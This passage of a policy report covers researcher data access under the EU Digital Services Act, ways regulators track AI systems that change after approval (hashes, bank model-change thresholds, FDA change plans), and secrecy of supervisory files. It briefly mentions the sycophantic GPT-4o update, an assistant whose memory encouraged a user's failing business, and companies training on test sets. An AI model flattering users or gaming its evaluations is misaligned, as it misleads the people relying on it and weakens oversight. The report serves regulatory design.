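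They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish one rejected them on 19 February 2026. As Goanta and Iamnitchi explain in *If at first you don’t succeed*, the application failed five of seven conditions:

- It did not prove that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers.
- It said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
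- It did not show that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- It did not justify the data and periods they had asked for.
- It did not explain well enough what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when they did.

The first failure was partly because the team had sent documents that were not in one of the Irish authority's official languages. The others were harder to fix. The team had described data security as they had in successful grant applications, but a coordinator's decision can end up in court, so it needs firmer evidence. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Much of the official guidance appeared only after the team had applied.

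Goanta and Iamnitchi accept a high burden of proof for data this sensitive, but the burden favours large universities with lawyers. It also creates work for the coordinators, which have limited staff and must read even the weak applications. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications that the coordinator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

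No application had got far enough for a coordinator to demand anything from a company, so none of this shows that companies have blocked the vetted route, and nobody knows how strongly they will resist.

### The fine on X

Requests for public data offer better evidence of how companies behave, because researchers make them directly to the companies. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. It was the Commission's first fine under the Act.

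Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that the Commission drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts. The Commission found that X had defined eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, and limited how much data successful applicants could collect. X had also banned researchers from scraping, or gathering public data with their own software. The Commission considered a complaint about how long access lasted but found no breach on that point.

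According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision means a platform cannot set prices that keep researchers out, turn them away because of where they work or live, or ban scraping in its terms of use. The Commission also rejected X's narrow definition of systemic risk. This may help applicants for non-public data, because they must link their projects to the same list of risks.

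X had to submit a plan for correcting the problems by mid-April 2026. The Commission had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, almost 17 months before it fined X, which was too long for researchers studying an election to wait.

Bruns also reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. Researchers whose applications are approved may still get poor data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains. AliExpress, a shopping site, avoided a decision on its handling of researchers' data requests by making binding promises to improve.

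### ChatGPT joins Google and Bing

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a *very large online search engine*, a category that had included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

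OpenAI has four months to prepare, so the extra duties begin around January 2027. It must then assess systemic risks every year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also pay for annual independent audits and give data to vetted researchers. Its EU base is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will handle researchers' requests.

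The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web and present the results in its own words, but it also answers many questions without searching, so the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". The woman in the earlier example could talk to her assistant about a failing business for months without it ever opening a web page.

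It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Commission has brought under the new duties. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports a narrow reading from the news outlet Politico, in which the duties cover the parts that retrieve information and largely leave out conversation. An answer about who is standing in a local election would be covered, but a follow-up discussion about whom to vote for might not be. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says the Act's strongest duties do not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependence, and has asked the Commission to clarify.

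Vermeulen and Lemoine think a broader reading is possible. They note that the Commission does not seem to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. The Act also requires a company to assess risks from a service's "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one. This is plausible because the same model writes both kinds of answer. But they mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which suggests that the rules can cover only part of an app.

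Marco Bassini of Tilburg University leaves the question open in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore. He points out that the Commission acted because the search function had passed the user threshold, but the designation simply names "ChatGPT". The Commission had not published the full decision by early September. Its first formal demand for information may show how broadly it reads its powers, though a court might later disagree with that reading.

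Memory is a difficult case because it serves both search and chat. Since 2025, OpenAI has let ChatGPT use memories to refine web searches. If ChatGPT has stored that a user is vegan and lives in Lyon, it can turn a request for somewhere to eat into a search for vegan restaurants there. Even on the narrow reading, memory used this way should be covered, since it affects which websites the user hears about. Memories that shape a private conversation about savings would be covered only if the chat function is. PPC Land also notes that the boundary between the assistant, its search, its memory and its advertising is not fixed.

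The brother's complaint could easily fall into this gap. OpenAI would have to assess the risks of ChatGPT finding a misleading article about the failing business, but might not have to assess the risks of it remembering the woman's enthusiasm and encouraging it for eight months.

### What could a researcher ask about memory?

Suppose the broad reading prevails and an economist wants to know whether ChatGPT's memory makes it more likely to encourage financial gambles. One user's losses would not be a systemic risk, but a tendency that affects many users might be. The economist could link the tendency to consumer protection, which the Act includes among the fundamental rights at risk, or to harm to mental well-being.

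From January 2027 she could ask for several things:

- the results of any A/B tests that compared users with memory on and memory off
- a dated list of changes to the system that decides what to remember and when to use it
- counts of how often answers about money drew on stored memories
- a sample of conversations about money, without names, together with the memories that ChatGPT retrieved for each answer

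The first two closely match the regulation's examples, which include test results and changelogs. The sample resembles data used to personalise recommendations. The list is only illustrative, so an objection from OpenAI that a chatbot's answer is not a recommendation should not settle the matter. The economist would still have to show that she needed people's private notes and that counts alone would not be enough. She could start with the counts and ask for the sample only if they showed signs of a problem. The coordinator would almost certainly confine the sample to a secure processing environment.

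Some of the material may no longer exist, because ChatGPT keeps revising its summary of each user. The regulation does not require companies to start saving data when a researcher applies. The Commission can order a company to keep documents, as it did with X, but a researcher cannot.

Even with a complete record, she could not test the system as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, by sending the same requests to frozen copies of its memory. Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data, and the regulation describes how a company should send or host those data. The regulation does not require a company to load a frozen memory into a model and let a researcher send it requests. The computing power in a secure processing environment is meant for analysing records.

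The economist might find that ChatGPT gave riskier advice to users when it had more stored memories about them. But people who use ChatGPT a lot may also ask riskier questions. With records alone, she could try to account for this by, for example, comparing similar questions, or she could rely on OpenAI's own A/B tests if it had run suitable ones. She couldn't remove one memory and ask the same question again to see whether the advice changed.

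A coordinator could perhaps argue for more, because the regulation allows "other access modalities" besides sending data or hosting it in a secure environment, and a test interface might be one. But these are ways of providing data, and OpenAI could answer that it does not hold data on answers ChatGPT has never given. A coordinator seems unlikely to start this dispute over one of its first requests. The economist could open ordinary accounts and spend months talking to ChatGPT as invented savers, but she would not know exactly what it had retrieved, and OpenAI might change the model halfway through.

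The Commission can follow up her findings more fully than she can, because it can order access to ChatGPT's algorithms and databases and question the engineers. The regulation expressly treats vetted research as useful for enforcement. AlgorithmWatch, which thinks enforcement of the Act has been too weak so far, worries that the Commission will not use research this way.

The same route would not cover the insurer's claims agent, because an insurer is not a very large platform or search engine. Lawmakers could still borrow parts of it for smaller deployments of adapted AI systems. An independent office could decide who sees the data, so that companies do not choose who scrutinizes them. The insurer could publish a catalogue of which versions of its agent it saves and for how long, which would cost little, so that researchers know what to request. Since a decision on access can take months,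 lawmakers should also require the insurer to preserve the relevant versions as soon as someone applies.

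## How do regulators keep track of a system that changes after approval?

A regulator examines only one version of a system before approving it. The company may then change the system, and customers may come to depend on a version that nobody outside the company has tested. Regulators of slot machines, bank models and medical devices have handled this problem in different ways. Nevada's gambling regulators check that a machine's software is identical to the approved copy. EU bank supervisors sort changes by size and kind and concentrate on the most important. The FDA can approve a change to a medical device before the manufacturer makes it.

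### Matching the approved copy

A slot machine's software decides who wins, so a small secret change could cheat thousands of players or empty the machine for an accomplice. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires a manufacturer to get approval before supplying a new machine. Officials may ask for up to two working models, which the state's laboratory can take apart. Only a licensed manufacturer may modify an approved machine, and it needs written permission first. In an emergency, such as when a change is needed to stop cheating, an official can approve the change orally, but the manufacturer must apply in writing within 15 days.

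A casino may have thousands of machines, so officials need a quick way to check that each one still runs the approved software. They use a *hash*, often called the software's signature, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. One method, SHA-1, turns a file of any length into a 160-bit number, usually written as 40 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6, but changing "dog" to "cog" gives a hash that begins de9f2c7f.

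There are more than a trillion trillion trillion possible hashes, so nobody could realistically alter an approved program without changing its hash. In 2017, researchers built two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer might use that method by preparing both files before seeking approval, but it wouldn't help a thief alter a program the state has already approved.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a gaming machine to check its own software whenever someone switches it on, resets it or opens its door. If the check fails, the machine must not run. Games that run from a central server must check themselves at least every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days.

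Machines must also let inspectors check their software on demand, including with a variant of SHA-1 that mixes a secret key into the calculation. If the inspector picks a new key each time, a rigged machine cannot repeat a stored answer. In 2008 Nevada released a program that calculates a hash and looks it up in a public database of approvals (Foley, 2008, *Nevada Gaming Device Approval Status Database*). Missouri requires newer machines to have a port through which officials can check the software without removing the circuit board (Missouri Code of State Regulations, *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication*).

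The connection officials use to inspect a machine can also be used to tamper with it. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, who worked for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, wrote a program for the laptops that its agents used to check slot machines. When an agent connected a laptop, the program installed code that made the machine pay a jackpot after a certain sequence of bets. Harris received a seven-year prison sentence, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. Officials who inspect an AI system should therefore use tools that can read its weights and memories but cannot change them.

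The insurance supervisor would learn very little about the claims agent's weekend retraining from a hash. The hash would change whether the retraining altered one refusal in a million or half of them. For the woman's assistant, a hash of the weights could be falsely reassuring. Her stored memories don't change the weights, so between the developer's updates the hash would stay the same even as the advice she received changed. A hash that also covered her memories would change after almost every conversation.

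Hashes would still help with record-keeping. Every weekend, the insurer could send its supervisor a hash of each new version, including its files and settings. The hash would reveal nothing about how the agent works. If the supervisor later asked for the version from May, it could recalculate the hash to confirm that the insurer had not substituted a more generous version.

Nevada also avoids some of the problem by restricting how slot machines adapt. A machine may not alter any of its functions in response to the share of bets it has actually kept, so it can't lower its payouts to make up for a week of large ones. It may sort players into categories by facts such as spending or skill and use those categories to choose which games to offer, but the system must log the reason for each player's category and keep the log for at least 30 days. A similar log for an AI assistant would show which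 memories it retrieved before each answer, which would be more useful to an investigator than proof that the model's weights matched the approved version.

### Sorting changes by size

A bank's internal model has to change as borrowers and the economy do, so supervisors should not require it to match the approved version exactly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets the rules for changing a model after supervisors have approved it. The bank needs permission for "material" changes, must give at least two months' notice of less important ones, and may report the rest afterwards. During those two months, the supervisor can object that the bank has misclassified the change.

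The numerical limits depend on how far a change lowers risk-weighted assets, the figure a bank uses to calculate its required capital. A change is material if it lowers them by at least 15 per cent for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5 per cent of the whole banking group's total for credit risk. A bank must give advance notice of a change that lowers them by at least 5 per cent for the loans the model covers.

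Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk. One model covers loans to small firms and another covers mortgages.

| Change | Fall for the model's own loans | Fall in the bank's total | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms: €8 billion to €7.7 billion | 3.75% | 0.3% | Report it afterwards |
| Small firms: €8 billion to €7.1 billion | 11.25% | 0.9% | Give two months' notice |
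| Small firms: €8 billion to €6.7 billion | 16.25% | 1.3% | Get permission |
| Mortgages: €40 billion to €38.4 billion | 4% | 1.6% | Get permission |

The mortgage change is small relative to its own model, but the model covers so many loans that the change matters to the whole bank. These limits apply only when the figure falls, because supervisors mainly worry that a bank will hold too little capital. An insurance supervisor would need limits in both directions, because an agent that refuses too many claims harms customers and one that pays too many could harm the insurer.

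A bank might try to stay below the limits by making many small changes. If each of 35 changes lowered the figure by 0.5 per cent, none would require notice on size alone, but together they would lower it by 16 per cent. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed rules, addresses this in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). Under the draft, a bank must count changes of the same nature as one and combine different changes that it makes at the same time. It may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but only under a plan that it has shown to the supervisor. If in doubt, the bank must choose the stricter group.

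Some changes need permission whatever their size. Under the draft, these include replacing a simple formula with a neural network, or switching from the bank's own default records to outside data. The EBA considered judging changes by size alone and found that about 70 per cent of those that had recently needed permission would no longer have needed it. It judged that too many, partly because a fundamental change may show its effects only at a different stage of the business cycle. A new model could give almost the same capital figure as the old one in a good year but a much lower figure in a recession.

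The European Banking Authority (EBA) is still trying to reduce the number of applications banks make to change their models. Banks had been applying so often that supervisors had less time for their own investigations, and banks had to wait to correct known faults. The EBA's draft standards would therefore let banks make many changes by notifying supervisors instead of asking permission. The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, and the EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards* page lists it as not yet applicable.

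The draft also covers changes to the bank's own checks. A bank must give two months' notice before dropping a test of how well its model predicts defaults or lowering the test's pass mark, but it can report stricter tests afterwards. This rule would transfer easily to AI, because a supervisor can see that a company has made its tests easier without understanding the model's weights.

The notice period would be harder to apply to the insurer's agent. The draft treats re-estimating a model as a change even when only the data are new, and requires notice if the bank does this beyond the usual yearly update. Under such a rule, the insurer would have to announce each weekend's retraining two months ahead, before the claims it planned to train on had arrived. It could retrain once a year instead, but the agent might then repeat mistakes for months after staff had corrected them.

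### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software normally have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages frequent retraining. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

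The FDA finished its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough for the manufacturer to test
- a protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against stated pass marks and release the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others

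A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies, and could release the retrained software if it passed its tests. If the software also turned out to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer could not advertise that ability under the plan, because doctors would be using the device for something the FDA had not reviewed.

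A plan can cover devices that learn separately at each site. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should state whether an update will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients, and whether the software will make the change automatically. But local learning is harder to test. Suppose a hospital checks its own version on 40 recent emergencies and the software detects 36. The true detection rate could plausibly be from about 77 to 96 per cent, so the hospital could not tell whether local training had helped. Pooling results from many hospitals would show whether the manufacturer's method of local training worked on average, but not whether one hospital's version was safe.

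Experience with the plans is still limited. The FDA authorised heart ultrasound software with such a plan in February 2020, before Congress passed the new section. By the time the guidance became final, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,000, and only a small minority had a plan. Most were "locked", meaning they did not learn in use. The plans are therefore a better precedent for a device that its manufacturer retrains, testing each version, than for one that changes by itself between patients.

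The insurer's weekly retraining is the first kind of change. Its plan could allow the agent to learn from the week's closed claims and staff corrections, using the same base model and tools. Each weekend the insurer would run the new version on several hundred test claims. It would release that version only if refusals stayed within an agreed range, overall and for groups such as older customers. Otherwise it would keep the previous version. The plan would also have to deal with foreseeable risks, such as staff who wrongly refuse a certain kind of claim and so teach the agent to do the same.

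Cursor already follows part of this procedure when it holds back a new version of its coding model that scores markedly worse, but it chooses its own tests and pass marks. Under an advance plan, a regulator would examine those tests and pass marks once, and the company could then retrain as often as it liked if it kept the results for inspection. A change outside the plan, such as a new base model or permission to pay claims without human approval, would need a new application.

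### Approving the rules for memory

Nobody could review every change to the woman's assistant, because each conversation may add a note or alter an old one. A regulator could instead review the assistant's rules for creating and using notes. The rules might set what it may store about a user's health or money, how often it rewrites its summary, how long it keeps earlier versions, and which notes it may retrieve when someone asks for financial advice.

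Only some of the memory designs that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested became much less safe with use, so the rules can make a large difference. A developer could therefore test its rules on invented users before applying them to real ones. It could repeat the tests whenever it changed the rules or the shared weights, since a new model may respond differently to the same notes.

Under bank rules, entering a new borrower's details into an approved model does not count as changing the model. The model accepts a fixed list of details, such as income and missed payments, and supervisors have reviewed how it uses each one. A developer might argue that an assistant's memory is also only data and needs no approval, but the assistant's notes can contain anything the user has said, including instructions. A note that the woman "prefers encouragement to criticism" could affect the assistant's answers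 about cooking, her brother and her savings in ways that nobody reviewed.

Even good rules can produce a bad result for one person. The developer may have tested the rules on a thousand invented users without including anyone who was excited about a failing business. Regulators who approve the rules would therefore also have to check some real assistants, which raises separate questions about sampling and privacy.

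### What would count as a material change?

Regulators have no measure of an assistant's advice comparable to required capital, and the insurer's refusal rate measures only part of what a claims agent does. They would have to choose several imperfect triggers for a new examination.

| Possible trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Results on a fixed test set move by more than an agreed amount | It detects only what the tests measure, and the company may train on them |
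| The system gets a new tool or power | It misses new ways of using old tools, and users may connect tools themselves |
| Stored memory passes a set volume | The amount stored reveals little about what the notes contain |
| The company changes the base model | A supplier may update the model without changing its name |
| The company drops or loosens a test | It does not help if the company had few tests to begin with |

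A fixed test set is the closest equivalent to the banks' figure, but its thresholds need to be set carefully because AI models' answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose the supervisor uses 500 test claims and sets the trigger at a change of 2 percentage points in the refusal rate. If the agent reverses its decision by chance on 5 per cent of the claims, as often in one direction as the other, the rate will typically move by about 1 point even when the agent hasn't changed. A weekly test would then set off the trigger two or three times a year by chance alone.

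Nevada reduces such false alarms for slot machines that involve skill. The machine compares its actual payouts with the expected ones every 10,000 games, and stops if they differ by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row. The insurance supervisor would do better to run each test several times on the same weekend and use the average, because waiting for three bad results would let a faulty agent decide claims for two more weeks. Repeating the tests takes little extra work when the claimants are invented.

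The supervisor should compare each week's results with those of the version it last examined, not with the previous week's. Otherwise the refusal rate could rise by 1 point every week for months without reaching the trigger. Whenever the supervisor replaced some of the test claims, it would also need to run the examined version on the new ones to keep the results comparable.

A system can do well on its tests and still have a problem that nobody tested for. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's standard tests and user trials before its release in April 2025. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. A regulator relying on the same tests would also have let the update through. Companies should therefore have to report serious doubts from their own testers, even when every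 score is within its limit.

A new tool is easier to notice. If the claims agent gains the power to send payments, a mistake that used to waste an employee's time can now lose money, and the supervisor can see that this matters without a statistical test. The trigger would be harder to apply to a general assistant, because users connect tools themselves, as the woman did with her mailbox, and the developer could not seek approval each time. It could get approval for each type of connection before offering it.

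Memory volume is the weakest of these triggers, although it is the easiest to measure. The risk from a growing memory depends on its design, so a single limit would be too strict for some products and too lax for others. Developers could also stay below the limit by summarising more aggressively, which might make the notes less accurate. At most, regulators could use a volume limit to set when the developer runs an automatic test on a frozen copy of the memory.

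Regulators could combine the triggers, as the bank rules do, and require a new examination after either a large shift in results or a listed type of change. They would also have to decide how the system may be used during the examination. A bank keeps using its old model until it gets permission for the new one, and the insurer could do the same if it had saved last week's version. The assistant's developer could return to older weights or memory rules, but restoring the woman's notes from April would erase eight months of information she may rely on. Until the examination is over, the developer could instead stop the assistant from using her memories when she asks about money, and change nothing else.

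## How is what the regulator sees kept secret?

An official who examines an adapted AI system may learn secrets that belong to three parties. In the insurer's case, the base model's maker wants to protect its weights and training methods. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards through further training. The insurer wants to protect its claim files and its way of settling claims. A rival could learn from these whom to poach, and a fraudster could learn which claims the insurer pays without checking. The claimants have told the insurer about their illnesses, accidents and debts, and the woman in the other example has told her assistant about her family and savings. A leak could expose these people to embarrassment or fraud, and nobody could undo it.

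The file for each weekly version of the claims agent can hold all three secrets. The version starts from the maker's weights and reflects the insurer's decisions. It might also reproduce a claimant's details, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

### Secrecy that binds the bank as well

In the United States, material that bank examiners collect or write is called *confidential supervisory information*, and neither the examiners' agency nor the bank may freely disclose it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets out its current rules in *Bank Supervision* (2026). With some exceptions, a bank needs the OCC's approval before it shows anyone an examination report or a letter from its supervisors. Anyone who discloses such material without permission appears to risk criminal penalties.

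The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it exempts records related to the examination of banks and other financial institutions. A new AI regulator would not have this exemption. It would have to rely on the Act's narrower exemptions for confidential business information and personal privacy, unless Congress added another.

Bank regulators keep their examinations confidential for two main reasons. Bankers speak more openly to examiners who will not repeat what they hear, and news of a bad report could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. The first reason also applies to AI, since an engineer may be more willing to explain a failed training run in private. But an AI assistant does not collapse because some of its users leave, so the case for hiding a supervisor's conclusions is weaker for AI than for banks.

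US agencies are proposing to relax the rules. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, published its plan in June 2026, and the OCC followed in August. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), banks could generally share confidential supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time.

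The OCC would also remove the reference to criminal penalties. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* points out that the restrictions would not cover information a bank created for its own business purposes. A law for AI should include the same exception. Otherwise a developer could refuse to discuss its own safety tests in public on the grounds that its supervisor had a copy.

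### The investor who asked for the file

Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company that ran a Ponzi scheme. He asked Germany's financial supervisor for its file on the company, including audit reports and internal documents. The supervisor refused, and the case reached the EU's highest court.

EU law bound the supervisor to *professional secrecy*. Its staff, and any experts it hired, could not disclose confidential information except in a summary that identified no company, or in certain other cases such as criminal proceedings. The law did not define "confidential". In Court of Justice of the European Union's *Baumeister* (2018), the judges decided that information does not become confidential merely because it is in a supervisor's file. It must meet two conditions:

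- It is not public.
- Disclosing it would probably harm the person who supplied it, someone else, or the system of supervision.

The supervisor must apply this test when somebody requests the information, because secrets can lose their importance. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its commercial position. The five-year rule does not apply to other secrets, such as a supervisor's own methods.

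The ruling gave Baumeister no automatic right to the file. It left the German court to apply the test, and it allows EU countries to withhold even the non-confidential parts of a file. In a later case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) added that supervisors may have to disclose secret material when someone needs it to defend themselves or to bring a civil claim. National authorities and courts must weigh the competing interests.

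Suppose the woman's brother asked an AI regulator for its file on her assistant. Under a similar rule, the regulator would have to withhold the developer's current training methods and his sister's notes. After five years, the developer would have to explain why its methods still mattered commercially to keep them secret. Her notes would remain secret because the harm from disclosing them doesn't depend on their commercial value. Old weights might also need protection for longer if they could still help someone commit a serious crime, even if they had no commercial value.

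### When disclosure takes a company's property

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to reveal a trade secret about a method or process learned during a drug inspection, or to use it for personal gain. FDA staff may share it within their department and, where relevant, with a court. The Trade Secrets Act covers federal employees more generally. An employee who violates it can go to prison for up to a year and loses their job.

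These laws discourage leaks, but the Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise. Congress can therefore authorise an agency to publish information a company gave it in confidence. The U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) whether the government must then compensate the company.

The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to get its pesticides registered. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to disclose much of such data to the public. It also let the agency use one company's data to assess a competitor's product, though in some cases only after ten years or if the competitor offered to pay. Monsanto argued that this took its property without the compensation the US constitution requires.

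The judges agreed that a trade secret can be property, and that disclosing one destroys its value because the owner can no longer exclude others from it. But they held that Monsanto could claim compensation only if it had reasonably relied on the government to keep the secret. That depended on what the law said when the company submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What pesticide law then said | Could disclosure or use for a competitor require compensation? |
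|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the secrecy of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose trade secrets or use them for competitors | Yes, if it broke this promise |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could do both, within stated limits | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could only ask for money. It could not stop the EPA from using the data.

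Lawmakers who want AI developers to hand over training methods should therefore state in advance what the regulator may later publish, because a vague promise of complete secrecy could become expensive. But the court also relied on the fact that Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily, in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the court held that the ordinary sale of produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. A developer that needs no licence to release an assistant could argue that its case is closer to *Horne* than to Monsanto's, though the argument would be weaker if the assistant had dangerous abilities.

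### The fight over traders' source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Computers place many of the orders, and software errors can be costly. In 2012 a coding error cost Knight Capital, a share-trading firm, more than $460 million.

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required certain firms to register, adopt controls on their automated orders, and keep their *source code*, the text of their programs as engineers write it. The CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge, but the proposed rule would have let it inspect the code without one. A trading firm's code contains its strategy, so a rival who read it could copy the strategy or trade against it.

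The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the proposal, and 19 more after a public meeting, all expressing concern. It issued a revised version in November 2016. Under that version, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016), the agency would have needed either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand approved by the commissioners themselves.

Giancarlo, one of the three commissioners, voted against this version. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice* (2016), he argued that the dispute was about whether the code's owners had any say. An owner can contest what the agency demands in a subpoena, when and in what form, but could not do so with a special call. A special call would not be quicker either, since both required a vote of the commissioners.

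Giancarlo also thought the proposal did too little to keep the code safe. The proposal mainly cited confidentiality laws that already applied. He suggested that officials read the code at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and return any copies afterwards. He mentioned that a former OCC employee had taken thousands of the agency's files on two removable drives before retiring and could not find the drives when the OCC asked for them.

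He also objected that a trading firm using another company's software would have been responsible for handing over that company's code, even though the firm did not control the code and suppliers had said they would refuse to provide it. A similar rule for AI would punish the insurer for failing to produce weights that only the base model's maker holds.

The dispute spread to Congress. In 2018 the House of Representatives voted 271 to 145 to require the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, to get a subpoena before demanding traders' source code, according to Bloomberg's *House Votes to Require SEC Subpoena for Traders' Source Code*. The bill did not become law.

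The CFTC dropped Regulation AT in June 2020 by three votes to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority ruled out compelling firms to disclose source code without a subpoena, and abandoned the registration requirement and the detailed trading controls. Dan Berkovitz, who dissented, accepted that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought others were worth keeping. The source code provision was not the only cause of the withdrawal, since firms had objected to other parts too, but demanding the industry's most valuable secret made the rest of the plan harder to save.

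Requiring a subpoena each time would work poorly for adapted AI. Supervisors need to look at systems before they suspect wrongdoing, and a court fight could last for months while the insurer replaced its agent every weekend. A law could require the insurer to save the relevant version at once, then allow it to contest whether officials may examine that version.

### Hackers in the Comptroller's email

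On 11 February 2025 Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity by an administrator account in the agency's email system. The next day the OCC confirmed that an intruder was using it to read staff emails, and disabled the account. American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that the intrusion began in May 2023, which would mean it lasted about 21 months, and that it exposed an estimated 148,000 emails. The mailboxes belonged to around 100 bank regulators, according to press reports collected in TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach*.

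The OCC (2025) told Congress on 8 April that the emails and attachments included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners had used in their work. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". A week later, the OCC (2025) wrote to bank chief executives that it was still trying to find out whether the intruder had obtained information about the banks' customers.

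Some banks responded by sending the OCC less. JPMorgan Chase and BNY Mellon paused electronic information sharing, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that Bank of America switched to channels it considered safer. Citigroup changed nothing, reportedly because it was already under special oversight conditions. A regulator with poor security can therefore lose access to data, most easily from the companies it has the least power over.

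In July 2026, US bank regulators changed how they handle banks' most sensitive material. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) asks banks to identify material that would be especially damaging if leaked, such as network diagrams or the results of simulated attacks on their computers. Examiners may then read it at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accept a summary. They can still take a copy if their superiors approve. The agencies also promise that once they establish that a serious breach has probably occurred and which banks it affects, they will warn those banks within 72 hours.

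SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants stronger limits. Its guide *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) lists AI models and their testing records among the material that officials should normally view through the company's systems. It advises banks not to share the results of simulated attacks at all and recommends screenshots over editable files.

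Screenshots are harder to misuse if stolen, but examiners cannot sort or search them. The FDA objects to locked spreadsheets for the same reason. SIFMA's members have good reason to fear another breach, but they also benefit when examiners see less. The US agencies have not accepted that a bank may withhold such material. When the Federal Reserve (2026) announced the joint statement, it said the agencies would have access to the material at all times during an examination.

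### Should a regulator hold copies of the weights?

An AI regulator should not normally copy a leading model's weights to its own computers. A stolen email about a bank's finances goes out of date, and the bank can repair any weakness it reveals. Stolen weights, by contrast, work as well for the thief as for the developer, who can neither recall nor fix them remotely. A government store of several developers' weights would be among the most attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service. Even Wills warns that supervising AI developers could make supervisors a target for hackers.

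Officials seldom need a copy of the file, because they can run their test claims on the insurer's systems or on an isolated computer at its premises and take away only the results. A hash of the file, sent in advance, would let them confirm that they were testing the right version.

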